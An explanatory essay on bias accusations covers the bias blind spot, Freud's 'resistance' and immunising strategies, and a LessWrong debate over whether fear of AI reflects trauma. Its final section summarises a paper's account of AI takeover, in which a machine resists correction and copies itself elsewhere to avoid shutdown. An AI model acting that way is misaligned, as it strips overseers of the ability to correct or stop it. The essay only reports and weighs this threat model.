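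Ballantyne then supposes that Aksel's father is a professional judge of such contests, specially trained to avoid favouring his own students. You can no longer infer that he is biased, because his training may counteract his affection. So a critic must also be unaware of anything that offsets the distorting factor. Critics could meet that condition by not looking, so Ballantyne suggests that they must have searched adequately for such things. People look for reasons why their opponents might be wrong, but rarely for what might have made them unusually careful.

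The argument has other weak points. The critic's theory about what distorts judgement may be wrong, and Ballantyne cites experiments in which people overestimated how biased others would be. Critics may also misread behaviour, because observers tend to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. When a cyclist crashes, onlookers may think him reckless, although he might be a good rider who was late for an appointment. The argument also discredits the critic if the same factor applies to them, as it would if Kirsten's aunt used it against Aksel's father.

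The remaining argument assumes that the critic is impartial. If one side of a dispute has made a mistake because of bias, and I am not biased, then the other side must be. The philosopher Richard Fumerton defends something like this. He admits that he risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk" when he says he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, but he believes it gives him a more neutral view of philosophical and political questions.

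Fumerton would first have to rule out other explanations of the mistake. Two people who seem equally well informed may have slightly different evidence, and a small difference can matter a lot. He would also need a good reason to think that he is unbiased, and psychologists have found that people are quick to think they are unbiased.

### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross ran three surveys in which people read short descriptions of biases, such as the self-serving bias (taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure). People then rated how much they and others showed each bias. They rated themselves as less biased than the others, who were the average American, classmates in a seminar or fellow travellers at an airport, depending on the survey.

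In a follow-up study, Pronin and colleagues explained to people who had rated themselves better than average how a bias could have affected those ratings, but the participants still insisted that they had been accurate and objective. In another study, people explained their own and a peer's performance on a test. They considered the peer's self-serving explanations biased but not their own, which were just as self-serving.

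Later experiments indicate the size of the effect. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 653 American and Canadian adults to rate themselves and other respondents on seven biases, using a scale from 1 to 7. Participants gave others an average rating of 4.73 and themselves 4.20. The psychologists then told them that 70% to 80% of people rate themselves better than average on desirable qualities, and asked how objective measures would compare with their self-ratings. About 58% said the measures would match, 22% said they would be more favourable, and 19% said they would be less favourable.

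One of three causes psychologists have proposed is that people judge themselves by looking inward and others by what they do. Biases seldom leave any trace that a person can notice, so an honest look inward usually finds nothing. As Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke put it, bad judgements "do not smell". Someone who has tried hard to be fair will remember the effort and may take it as proof of success. Pronin and Kugler reported in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) that people relied more on introspection than on behaviour when they assessed themselves, but not when they assessed others. In some of these experiments, observers who read or listened to other people's accounts of their thoughts believed the accounts, but still thought they were less biased than those people.

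Another proposed cause is "naive realism", the assumption that one sees things as they are. People who assume this expect any informed and objective person to agree with them, so they suspect bias when someone doesn't. In an experiment that Ballantyne describes, American and Canadian students rated how far self-interest had influenced the US president's decision to invade Iraq. Students who opposed the invasion rated that influence higher than those who supported it.

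The last cause is self-flattery. In a survey of college teachers, 94% said they did above-average work. Being unbiased is a desirable trait, so people overrate themselves on it too.

Ballantyne concludes that Fumerton's sense of his own neutrality should not reassure him, just as the pilot who might be short of oxygen could not rule that out by noticing that her thinking felt normal. Fumerton needs a check on his judgement that does not rely on introspection, as the pilot needed an oxygen detector. Good checks are scarce. According to Wilson and Brekke, people fail to correct a bias if they are unaware of it, cannot control it, have a wrong theory of how it works or don't care enough. One of the better techniques is to argue against one's own first judgement, but people who find it hard to think of opposing arguments may take the difficulty as a sign that they were right.

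### Whether the blind spot is an error

Mandel and colleagues suggest a less embarrassing explanation. Before people in these experiments give any ratings, they read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people. When they then rate the average respondent, they may sensibly repeat what they have just read. They have read nothing about themselves in particular, so they have more freedom in rating themselves. On this account, the gap comes largely from how the experimenters ask the question.

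If so, people's ratings of others should vary less than their ratings of themselves, and more of the ratings of others should fall above the middle of the scale. Both predictions held in two experiments with 1,057 people in total.

| | First experiment (653 people) | Second experiment (404 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of others | 4.73 | 4.84 |
| Average rating of oneself | 4.20 | 4.36 |
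| People who put others above the midpoint | 74% | 78% |
| People who put themselves above the midpoint | 50% | 62% |

These tests are weak, however. People differ from one another, so their ratings of themselves should vary more than their guesses about an average. And if people think others are more biased than themselves, for any reason, more of their ratings of others will lie above the midpoint.

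The wording of the first experiment allows a slightly better test. The descriptions of seven biases attributed the tendency only to "some people", while the descriptions of six others attributed it to people in general. If participants were repeating what they had read, they should have rated others higher on those six. The averages were 4.72 for the six and 4.78 for the seven. The comparison is rough because the biases differ, but it does not support the conversational explanation.

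Mandel and colleagues also point out that in the 2002 research, people who rated one of their parents saw no more bias in the parent than in themselves. This might be because they know their parents as individuals and don't need to rely on a statement about people in general, or because people flatter their families as well as themselves.

The 2022 experiments weaken part of Ballantyne's account. Participants said they relied more on how people behave than on introspection even when rating themselves, contrary to what Pronin and Kugler had found. Differences in how people used introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. If the conversational explanation is right, the ratings also don't show that people misjudge themselves, so Ballantyne can't treat them as a warning like the one the pilot received.

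But another result from the same experiments helps him. In the second experiment, participants also did tasks that measured six of the biases they had rated. Those who thought themselves less biased than others showed less bias only for the halo effect, the tendency to assume that attractive people have other good qualities. So a person's belief that they are less biased than others is not much evidence that they are, whatever makes them believe it, and Fumerton's argument depends on that belief being good evidence.

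### From groups to individuals

Experiments can show that wishes or prior opinions influence people's reasoning. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder to 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study found that it deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. Students tended to think that the study supporting their own view was the better one. For some students, the psychologists had swapped which method went with which result, so the quality of the methods could not explain the pattern.

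This shows that prior opinions affected the students as a group, but it does not identify which students would have judged differently if the results had been reversed. A supporter of the death penalty who criticised the study that went against her view may have noticed a flaw that she would have criticised whatever the study found. To find out, the psychologists would have needed her opinion of the same study with the opposite result, but reading one version would have prejudiced her opinion of the other.

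Mandel and colleagues' tasks have the same limit. To test for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, they gave two groups different versions of a problem. The groups' average answers were 5.84 and 4.90. No participant answered both versions, so the results don't show whether a person who answered 6 was biased.

A reliable group difference can also have many exceptions. The gap between 4.73 and 4.20 in the first experiment was far too large to be due to chance. But if the individual gaps followed a bell curve, about three in ten participants did not rate themselves as less biased than the average respondent, so a critic who told a randomly chosen participant "you think you are less biased than other people" would be wrong about 30% of the time.

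Showing that one person is biased usually takes a record of many judgements in which their interests pointed in different directions. Spectators can compare a referee's calls, for example, to see whether he repeatedly penalises one team for contact that he ignores from the other. A commenter on a blog post about bias proposed testing political partisans in a similar way, by comparing how seriously they take scandals on their own side and on the other. Someone who always finds the other side's scandals worse has some reason to distrust their own judgement on harder questions.

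What looks like bias may be a sensible use of what a person already believes. If a thermometer shows that a healthy person's temperature is 50°C, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. Suppose a student is 90% confident, for good reasons, that the death penalty deters murder, and that 70% of studies are sound and get the right answer, while the other 30% are equally likely to support either answer. She should then think a study that supports her view is 81% likely to be sound, and one that contradicts it only 32% likely. A student with equally strong reasons for the opposite view should rate the same studies the other way round. An observer who saw only their ratings might think both students were biased.

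The unwelcome study should still reduce the first student's confidence from 90% to 61%, and the welcome one should bring it back to 90%. But the students in 1979 reported that their views had become stronger. Their prior beliefs alone do not justify that, although a student who examined the unwelcome study more closely might have found real faults in it.

In *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism*, McWilliams (2021) argues that people who gather and process political evidence in a self-serving way may still have justified beliefs, if justification depends only on the evidence a person has at the time. A critic who shows that someone searched selectively has therefore not yet shown that their belief is unreasonable. But someone who knows that she looks for faults mainly in unwelcome studies is like a reader whose evidence came from an advocate, and she should allow for what she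 would have found by checking the other studies as closely.

### Why disagreement itself looks like bias

Thomas Kelly explains more generally why opponents call each other biased. He holds that bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness," according to a review of his book *Bias* in Public Discourse (2023). A court is biased if it convicts innocent people because of their race, but not necessarily if it sometimes convicts them by accident.

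On this account, people's opinions about a subject affect where they see bias. Suppose one reader thinks that immigration has no effect on wages, and another thinks that it lowers them by 4%. A newspaper that regularly puts the figure at 2% will seem biased to both, because the first thinks it keeps overstating the effect and the second thinks it keeps understating it. Neither reader needs to be vain or to have misjudged their own mind to see bias here. If one of them is right about wages, that reader is also right that the newspaper is consistently wrong in one direction.

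In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes an experiment in which partisans watched a video about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that was meant to be neutral. Pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian viewers each thought the video favoured the other side.

Kelly concludes that two people with opposed political views are each bound to think the other is biased, even if they are equally rational and have the same evidence. That seems too quick, because someone who keeps making mistakes in one direction may just have misleading evidence. People who believed that the sun circles the earth before anyone had good reason to think otherwise were wrong, but not biased against the truth. Disagreement gives a person reason to think the other side is mistaken, but it does not by itself show that bias produced the mistake.

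The reviewer, who opposed abortion, describes teaching a course on moral issues at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. A colleague who supported abortion rights asked how he could cover the subject fairly. He asked whether she would wonder the same about a professor who shared her view. "But that's different," she said, and went back to her office. Even if her view is correct and only the professor who opposes abortion is mistaken, that does not show which of the two would teach the subject fairly, because an advocate of a correct view can still present the other side badly.

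Kelly does not think that such symmetry must lead to scepticism. According to *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024), he holds that someone who is in fact unbiased can rely on that fact to conclude that the person who disagrees with them is biased. He thinks that some circular reasoning of this kind is permissible, and that people in a good position can know things that people in a bad position cannot.

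This argument is close to Fumerton's and has a similar weakness. A biased person who reasons in the same way will feel just as entitled to the conclusion, and an onlooker can't tell from the reasoning which of the two is unbiased. Machuca thinks that people in real disputes rarely know enough about their own reliability or their opponents' for self-trust to favour their own side. Kelly may be right about what an unbiased person is entitled to believe, but convincing anyone else requires evidence that the other side does not already dispute.

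### When it helps to point out a bias

Alexander thinks most public arguments about bias do more harm than good, partly because they are easy to make. People might favour colonising the moon because they grew up with science fiction or because defence companies lobbied for it. They might oppose it because they dislike technology or because Donald Trump supports it. A critic can find a possible source of bias on either side of almost any question, and can invent a name for it. People also tend to notice the biases that work against their own side and think the others unimportant.

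Alexander adds that such arguments don't advance the discussion. A straight man already knows he is straight, so telling him that this may bias him gives him no new information. If he examines his opinion and it still seems right, it is unclear what he should do. Alexander assumes that a self-aware person has usually allowed for such influences already. Research on the bias blind spot makes that doubtful, since people can know that a bias is common and deny that it affected them. But Alexander is right that the man can't work out from the remark how far to change his mind.

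It can also be unclear which side is biased. When a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher has more to lose, but she also knows more about teaching. Alexander finds no clear principle for deciding whether to trust people more or less when they have more at stake. He suspects that people credit the more affected side with special insight if it agrees with them and call it self-interested if it doesn't.

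The likelihood ratio can reflect both a speaker's knowledge and their interest. Suppose the question is whether the cut would drive many teachers out of the profession. The teacher would say yes with probability 0.9 if it would and 0.6 if it would not. The plumber, who has little at stake but knows less, would say yes with probability 0.6 if it would and 0.4 if it would not. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so their warnings deserve equal weight, and a listener who began at 50% should move to 60% on hearing either. If they say that few teachers would leave, the teacher's answer is much stronger evidence. It should move the listener from 50% to 20%, while the plumber's should move her only to 40%.

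In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and some disputes are about more than facts. Alexander imagines King Edward and a Jew debating whether to expel all the Jews from England. It would be perverse to discount the Jew's opinion because he has more at stake. He knows better than the king what expulsion would do to him and his family, and that harm is itself a reason against it. If the two also disagreed about a question of fact, such as the effect on trade, a listener could ask what each had been able to observe.

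Alexander allows several exceptions to his advice:

- **The bias is surprising information.** Someone who learns that a drug's manufacturer ran the study supporting it may not have known this.
- **Someone has measured it.** Alexander's example is a finding that 90% of social scientists are registered Democrats.
- **A less biased source exists.** A reader who distrusts drug companies can turn to independent laboratories, but someone who thinks all economists are biased towards capitalism may have no one else to consult.
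- **The remark comes in private from a trusted friend.** Alexander would take it seriously from a well-meaning person who understood how easily such arguments go wrong.
- **People are examining themselves.** They know more about their own history than a stranger does and are less likely to invent accusations.

Counting the party members among social scientists, as in the example, does not measure bias in their work. To show bias, a critic would need something like Oostrom's comparison of drug trials, in which the same drugs looked better in trials their makers paid for. The count does show that the imbalance is real, which gives other researchers a reason to check whether it affects the results.

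Alexander recommends self-examination that goes beyond introspection, so it could help even if introspection cannot detect bias. He suspects that he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty and tried to hurt him, so he reads communist books and looks for good communist arguments. Even if he is wrong about the cause of his opinion, he may find an argument that he had missed.

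A reader of his essay suggested that critics could help other people in the same way. A supporter of Israel who says that its military actions have been proportionate will probably ignore the reply "you only believe that because you are a white Christian." He might listen to someone who said that he may have missed some information because of his background, and then pointed him to a humanitarian organisation's reports. He can judge the reports for himself, even if the remark about his background was wrong.

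Ballantyne looks to rules that do not require people to detect their own biases. Parents readily admit they are biased about their children, perhaps because they would rather seem loyal than impartial. Academic institutions expect journal editors and deans to withdraw from decisions on which they may be biased. Such a rule would keep Aksel's father off the jury at his son's contest without anyone having to decide whether the father's training had made him fair.

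## When does a psychological diagnosis become impossible to refute?

A psychological diagnosis becomes impossible to refute when the person who makes it would take any response as a sign that it is right. Aksel's father can admit that he is biased about his son, because he knows how he feels. If a critic tells him that an unconscious fear shapes his opinions, he will probably answer that he feels no such fear. The critic can then reply that of course he denies it, since nobody feels an unconscious fear.

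### Freud's answer to his critics

In psychoanalysis, Freud's theory of the mind and method of treatment, a defence mechanism is an unconscious process that protects a person from a painful thought or feeling. The best known, repression, keeps a forbidden wish out of awareness. Freud thought patients would fight any attempt to uncover such a wish, and he called this "resistance". A patient who rejected an interpretation might therefore be confirming it.

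Freud used the same idea against people who rejected psychoanalysis. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) quotes a 1910 passage in which Freud reasons that his critics, being human, have repressions too. He says they resist the theory as his patients do, and that their resistance "finds it easy to disguise itself as an intellectual rejection". Freud devoted a 1925 essay, *The Resistances to Psycho-Analysis*, to the subject.

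The company's payment to the skin-cream scientist was on record, but the only reason to think that Freud's critics had these repressions was the theory they were disputing.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He complained that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers", a remark Adolf Grünbaum quotes in *The degeneration of Popper's theory of demarcation*.

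Grünbaum disagreed with Popper and called Freud's theory "demonstrably falsifiable" in an interview with the website Simply Charly. He thought that Popper had failed to imagine any contrary evidence and had wrongly concluded that there could be none. Freud himself once thought he had found some, and he described the case in his 1915 paper *A case of paranoia running counter to the psycho-analytic theory of the disease*. He had traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, but this patient was a woman who believed that a man was persecuting her. After a second interview, Freud decided that her original persecutor was an older woman, so the case fitted his theory.

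Grünbaum considered Freud's claims falsifiable, but he was not defending them. He pointed out that "the moon is made of green cheese" is falsifiable too. In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), he argued that Freud's reasoning for his main hypotheses was "fundamentally flawed", and that what patients say in treatment is itself doubtful evidence.

Popper and Grünbaum partly disagreed about what counts as Freud's theory. Grünbaum wanted to separate the theory from the stubbornness of its defenders. Boudry replies that nobody has the authority to say where the theory ends and the excuses begin. He adds that the argument from resistance follows from Freud's central ideas, because if Freud was right about the mind, people would resist hearing about it. Popper and Grünbaum may each have been right about part of the theory, since the claim about paranoia can fail a test, but a defender can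 use the idea of resistance to explain away the failure.

Stubbornness alone is a poor sign of bad science. Butterflies and Wheels' *Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?* points out that scientists have often held on to a theory despite apparently contrary data and turned out to be right. The essay's more serious charge is that Freud reported confirmations he must have known he did not have.

### How defenders protect a theory from evidence

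Boudry and the philosopher Johan Braeckman define one such defence, the immunising strategy, as an argument that defenders bring in from outside a theory and that makes it more or less invulnerable to criticism or evidence. If the protection is part of the theory's own structure, they call it an "epistemic defense mechanism". They use Freud's phrase for a feature of a theory, not a process in anyone's mind.

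Boudry describes five types, which can work either way:

| What defenders do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make vague claims, or weaken a claim once it fails | When Christ did not return in 1873–74, Jehovah's Witnesses said that he had come invisibly |
| Infer a hidden cause only from its results | A water diviner left out his failures because his powers "aren't working at that time" |
| Treat contrary evidence, or the people who offer it, as part of what the theory predicts | Marxists put criticism down to the critic's "bourgeois class consciousness" |
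| Reject the standards of the test | Alternative therapists say that every patient is unique, so clinical trials cannot assess their treatments |
| Add an excuse after a failure | Parapsychologists say that sceptical observers suppress psychic powers |

Freud's remarks about his critics belong in the third row, and so does a letter in which L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, told his followers that everyone who attacked the movement had crimes to hide. A follower who believed him could take every criticism as evidence of the critic's crimes and never as a reason to doubt the movement.

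People who argue this way may be sincere. Scientists also protect their theories with extra assumptions, and sometimes they should. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They used this assumption to work out where to look, and observers found Neptune there. Nobody can use the diviner's excuse to predict when his powers will work.

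### What a denial is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a man unconsciously resents his brother. The analyst suggests this to him, and he either agrees or denies it. How his answer should change that estimate depends on how likely people are to deny such a suggestion when it is right and how likely they are to deny it when it is wrong.

| Assumption | Denies it if it is right | Denies it if it is wrong | Chance it is right after a denial | Chance it is right after agreement |
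|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial is equally likely either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| Resistance makes denial more likely | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| People reject false suggestions more often | 0.8 | 0.95 | 46% | 80% |

If people are equally likely to deny the suggestion whether or not it is right, they are also equally likely to agree with it either way. Neither response is then evidence, so an analyst who started at 50% should stay there.

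Denial can support a diagnosis only if admission counts against it. If resistance makes people with the resentment more likely to deny it than people without it, then it also makes them less likely to admit it. An analyst who treats "no" as a sign of resistance and "yes" as a sign of insight, and counts both as support for the diagnosis, has made a mistake about probability, even if the diagnosis is true. Freud answered this complaint in a 1937 paper, saying that a patient's yes or no meant little by itself and that he looked for indirect signs, such as new memories.

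An analyst might also look at how the man denies the resentment. An angry denial would be evidence of it if people with a hidden resentment lose their temper more often than people wrongly accused of one. But false accusations make people angry too, so someone would have to measure both rates.

Freud's critics would have rejected psychoanalysis if it exposed their repressions, but also if the evidence for it was poor. Their rejection is weak evidence for either explanation, so it makes more sense to examine their objections.

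### Valentine's diagnosis of fear about AI

Freud never said what would have convinced him that his critics were not resisting. A more recent diagnosis concerns LessWrong, where many members fear that AI more capable than people will kill everyone. Valentine, a writer who had joined the community in 2011, suspected that something besides evidence was feeding this fear. Valentine's June 2025 post there, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, included an offer to test the diagnosis.

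Valentine's parents had lived through warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation. They met each new alarm with "Yep. This again." His father thought that people who cannot face their own death project the fear onto the world. Valentine suggests that the source may lie earlier, in something many very clever people suffered in infancy, before they had words or even a sense of time, such as a mother who would not hold them. In his account, part of such a person is still crying to be held, and can cry only by making the world look horrifying. When these people meet, they agree about how terrible everything is, and they cry louder because agreement feels only a little like comfort and doesn't provide it.

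On this account, they cannot see what is happening because the pain affects everything they might use to examine it. They also reject anyone who points it out, because talking about feelings seems to make a real danger less urgent. Both ideas resemble Freud's account of his critics.

But Valentine is much more careful than Freud. He writes that there is "a real concern" about AI, and in a reply he says his best guess is that people have exaggerated the danger but not invented it. He isn't sure that trauma has anything to do with it. He also admits that if he is wrong, it might be hard to show that he is, and says that people confident in their view of AI could reasonably ignore his idea as "a hard-to-falsify distraction".

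As a remedy, he wants the community to stop and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today". He compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level. He picked the date because a much-discussed scenario called AI 2027 described drastic changes by then. Without a set date, he expected members to keep finding that disaster was a little further off than they had thought but still just around the corner.

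Fixing a test in advance protects well against excuses made afterwards, but only if the outcome is more likely on one view than on the other. Most of the replies were about whether this test met that condition.

### Bulverism and people outside the community

One commenter found the trauma idea "too much like Bulverism for my taste". Valentine answered that he hoped to name clear signs that would show whether he was right or wrong, and then check for them. This is a fair answer to the charge as Lewis meant it. Bulver assumes that his opponent is wrong, but Valentine told another commenter that he thought the chance of the danger being all projection was "nonzero, but close to zero".

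Another commenter objected that the diagnosis implies that the people it describes cannot judge their own arguments, and thought this came close to gaslighting (manipulating people into doubting their own perceptions). Valentine did use the diagnosis that way in the replies. When someone listed reasons to take the danger more seriously, he asked readers to distinguish a world heading for disaster from one in which terrified people project their terror onto AI. He wrote that few if any arguments for the danger, however sound, could show which world we are in, though he did not claim that nothing could.

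Another commenter replied that AI could be dangerous or not, and people could be terrified or not, in any combination. Valentine is right that a sound argument for AI being dangerous reveals nothing about anyone's infancy, but it is still a reason to think that AI is dangerous and that some alarm is warranted. Valentine answered that people with distorted judgement may be unable to tell what is real. They would then be like the pilot who might be short of oxygen, but without a ground control that knows the symptoms and the error rate. Readers who have no such trauma could also check the arguments for them.

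Some of those readers have already reached similar conclusions. One irritated commenter named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and wrote that how they were held as babies had no bearing on whether an uncontrolled superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is dangerous. Another cited a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, in which many leading researchers called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Trauma among LessWrong members cannot explain why people elsewhere agree with them. As with Goldman's experts, how much this agreement adds to the evidence depends on whether the outsiders reached their conclusions independently or took them from LessWrong.

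Valentine also answered a commenter who asked whether he would still suspect trauma if AI 2027's forecasts failed and the team behind it had nothing to do with the community. He thought he would, because frightening predictions seem to spread just by being frightening. That explanation is more plausible than a theory about infancy, and it covers outsiders. But it only explains why a forecast became popular, and a forecast that spread because it was frightening could still be correct.

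Valentine treated counterexamples less well. One commenter claimed to be more traumatised than most people on the forum, but expected powerful AI much later than they did. Valentine counted this as only a little evidence against him, because he thought the kind of trauma, the person's ways of coping and their opportunities in life all had to combine in the right way. Boudry describes a similar move by Freud, who believed that healthy people have the same repressed wishes as his patients, and that the amount of "libido", or sexual energy, decides who falls ill. Freud admitted that analysts could infer this amount only after the illness had appeared. If nobody can say beforehand which combination leads to alarm about AI, a traumatised person who stays calm can never count against the theory.

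In the same reply, Valentine wrote that he did not much care about the trauma theory in particular. He wanted to point out that people seem drawn to doom for reasons other than truth. He had already written in the post that he was not attached to the details, so the reply did not change his position. But this broader claim leaves a critic with less to test, since almost any unhealthy interest in disaster would fit it.

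### Why 2028 was a poor test

Oliver Habryka, who posts on the forum as habryka, objected to the date. Most people he knew who expected powerful AI fairly soon thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. By his rough estimate, the date made no sense under about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Valentine replied that he had not known this, and conceded that he had failed to engage with people's actual predictions.

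A commenter named Random Developer called 2028 "a terrible year" for changing one's mind, because they expect the next few years to look much the same whether AI becomes catastrophic or fizzles out. Evidence from those years would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that something unmistakable will happen before January 2028 if people's alarm is warranted, and no chance if it is inflated. The probability that nothing happens by then is therefore 80% if the alarm is warranted and 100% if it is inflated. If nothing happens, someone who began 50% confident that the alarm is inflated should end up 56% confident, which gives a whole community little reason to change course.

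Other tests could be more informative. One commenter was 80% confident that language models would lead to superintelligence if companies kept scaling them up and training them with rewards. They said they would lower that to 70% if no AI had produced a groundbreaking paper in science or mathematics by 2027. The change is modest, but the commenter specified in advance both what would prompt it and how large it would be.

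Another objection was that the date tests the wrong thing. If AI has changed little by 2028, superintelligence is probably further away than people thought, but that is little evidence about how dangerous it will be when it arrives. The commenter who raised this thought it would be more reassuring if progress came to need even faster growth in computing power, or if methods improved more slowly even though programmers everywhere were using better and better AI. Building a superintelligence and seeing what happens would settle the matter, but the commenter compared this to pulling a trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded.

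Valentine accepted most of this but said it missed his question. He wanted to know what people should expect to see if they talk about doom so much because of distress rather than an accurate view of the situation. He was not asking what would show that AI is further off.

### What would separate inflated alarm from warranted alarm

A commenter suggested measuring how bad people feel. Researchers could use PANAS, a standard questionnaire about positive and negative moods, or heart rates from smartwatches, and compare people before and after they become convinced of the danger. But someone who has good reason to expect a catastrophe will also feel bad. High distress is likely whether or not the diagnosis is correct, so distress alone cannot show which is the case.

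The commenter's better suggestion is to check whether people who believe in the danger become less likely to believe in it after taking up a practice that improves their mental health. To test this properly, researchers would have to offer the practice to a random half of a group and later ask everyone how likely they think disaster is. If those who felt better also gave lower estimates without learning anything new about AI, their mood must have been affecting their judgement.

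Even that would not show which mood led to the better estimate. Some people were calm about Covid at the start of the pandemic and were wrong. Another commenter recalled people saying to stop making a big deal of it, and one acquaintance advising not to think about it at all.

To find out whose judgement is better, someone has to compare it with what happens. Researchers could measure members' distress, ask them how likely various alarming events are within the next year, and record which ones happen. Suppose the most distressed members gave these events a 40% chance on average and the calmest gave them 20%. If about 20% of the events happened, distress would be associated with overestimating the danger. If about 40% happened, the calmest members would have underestimated it, and their bias would be the one to explain. This test does not rely on anyone's account of their own childhood.

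A run of forecasts that come too early would support the same conclusion, though Valentine thought this a slow and noisy test. Delays can also end abruptly. A commenter remembered that the cryptocurrency network Ethereum had put off a technical change for years. In June 2022 the commenter's brother bet that the change would take at least two more years, and it happened that September.

Another proposal was to look at what people pay attention to. The commenter who made it thought that the question of when powerful AI will arrive affects people's emotions more than it matters for strategy, while research into how AI systems work internally matters a good deal and frightens nobody. If a community spends too much time on dates and too little on that research, its choices are probably emotional. The commenter's impression was that Valentine's description fitted most of the people involved, while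 a separate group was thinking strategically.

Anybody can start on this test now, without a psychological examination, but it requires agreement about what matters for strategy. Habryka thought it reasonable to give extra attention to early dates because governments would have to act at once in those cases. Someone replied that early dates get attention for other reasons, and that it would be a coincidence if those reasons produced the right amount of attention.

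None of these tests would distinguish trauma from other explanations. Nate Showell, another commenter, suggested that belief in a coming apocalypse gives people an excuse to avoid smaller problems, like overdue bills and dirty dishes. Someone else thought that people who work on an unusual problem are lonely, and that a shared worry gives them company. Either motive would produce the same fixation on doom as trauma. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know, for example, whether the most alarmed people had neglected their bills before they read about AI.

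Valentine warned that such research can go wrong when people report on themselves. He recalled an article about patients with absurd beliefs who gave them up for a few minutes when doctors put ice-cold water in one ear, and who later denied ever having given them up. Yudkowsky tried the water and reported that he had not changed his mind about anything notable. Other people pointed out that he would have reported the same if it had worked. His report was therefore no evidence either way, but a friend could have settled the question by writing down what he said at the time.

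### The 2028 condition in December 2026

In December 2026, thirteen months before the proposed review, AI no longer feels basically the same as it did in June 2025. In July 2025, the month after Valentine's post, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI has kept improving since. The commenter who complained of Bulverism had expected 2028 to look mostly like 2025, which now seems unlikely.

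If the condition fails, the community will have no reason to hold the review on the terms Valentine first gave. But he also described the condition as seeing "more evidence of increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". That version could easily hold in January 2028, with AI far more capable, the warnings louder, and everyone still alive. He told Habryka that he expected things to go on looking "ever more dire". So the rapid progress that would make the condition fail as first worded is compatible with the second wording. Valentine said he could not define the condition precisely and asked for suggestions, but the discussion did not produce an agreed definition.

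A failed condition also would not show that he was wrong about the psychology. How fast AI improves does not depend on what happened to LessWrong members in infancy. It bears on his claim only through their forecasts, since those who expected rapid progress have less to explain than if progress had stalled. They could still have exaggerated the danger out of distress, even if they were right about the speed. A stall would not have proved him right either, because people who are not distressed also make wrong forecasts.

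## What have attacks on the reasoning of people who warn about AI shown?

Attacks on the reasoning of people who warn about AI have given outsiders some reason to rely less on those people's word, but have shown very little about how dangerous AI is. Critics commonly say that the warnings are a religion or a sales pitch, that the people giving them have a poor record, that one side has had far more time to prepare its case, or that no evidence could prove the warnings wrong. Few trace the warnings back to infancy, as Valentine did.

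### What the warnings claim

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two ways in which people think AI could wipe out humanity. One is accident or misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, which doesn't require a machine with plans of its own. The other, which gets more attention, is an AI that escapes human control. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

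1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want a machine to do, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold.
2. Whatever a machine's goal is, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and gains resources.
3. An AI that can improve its own design might do so again and again, until it far exceeds human intelligence.
4. If people then noticed that its goal was wrong, it would resist their attempts to correct it.
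5. A superintelligent machine would probably win.

Anyone who doubts the conclusion can challenge one of these steps, but many popular criticisms don't. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three that often appear in the press:

| Argument | Conclusion | Is it about how likely catastrophe is? |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now | No |
| Human frailty | Reducing human recklessness and malice would deal with the danger, so takeover scenarios need few resources | Only indirectly, since it concerns how a catastrophe would come about |
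| Checkpoints | People will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI | Yes |

Talk of extinction could distract governments whether the chance of extinction is high or tiny. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that such talk has distracted governments. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

The checkpoints argument holds that people could stop a dangerous AI before or after it is built. The psychologist Steven Pinker's short version is that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Others say that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, or that people could turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would by definition be good at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it could copy itself elsewhere before anyone turned it off. That answer works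 only if AI acquires such abilities before people notice that something is wrong. Swoboda and colleagues find stopping before such an AI is built more promising, but doubt that people would recognise when to stop or agree to do so. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading company joined.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for that institute. His job is a reason to check whether the paper has overlooked stronger arguments against the risk, but readers can judge its replies for themselves.

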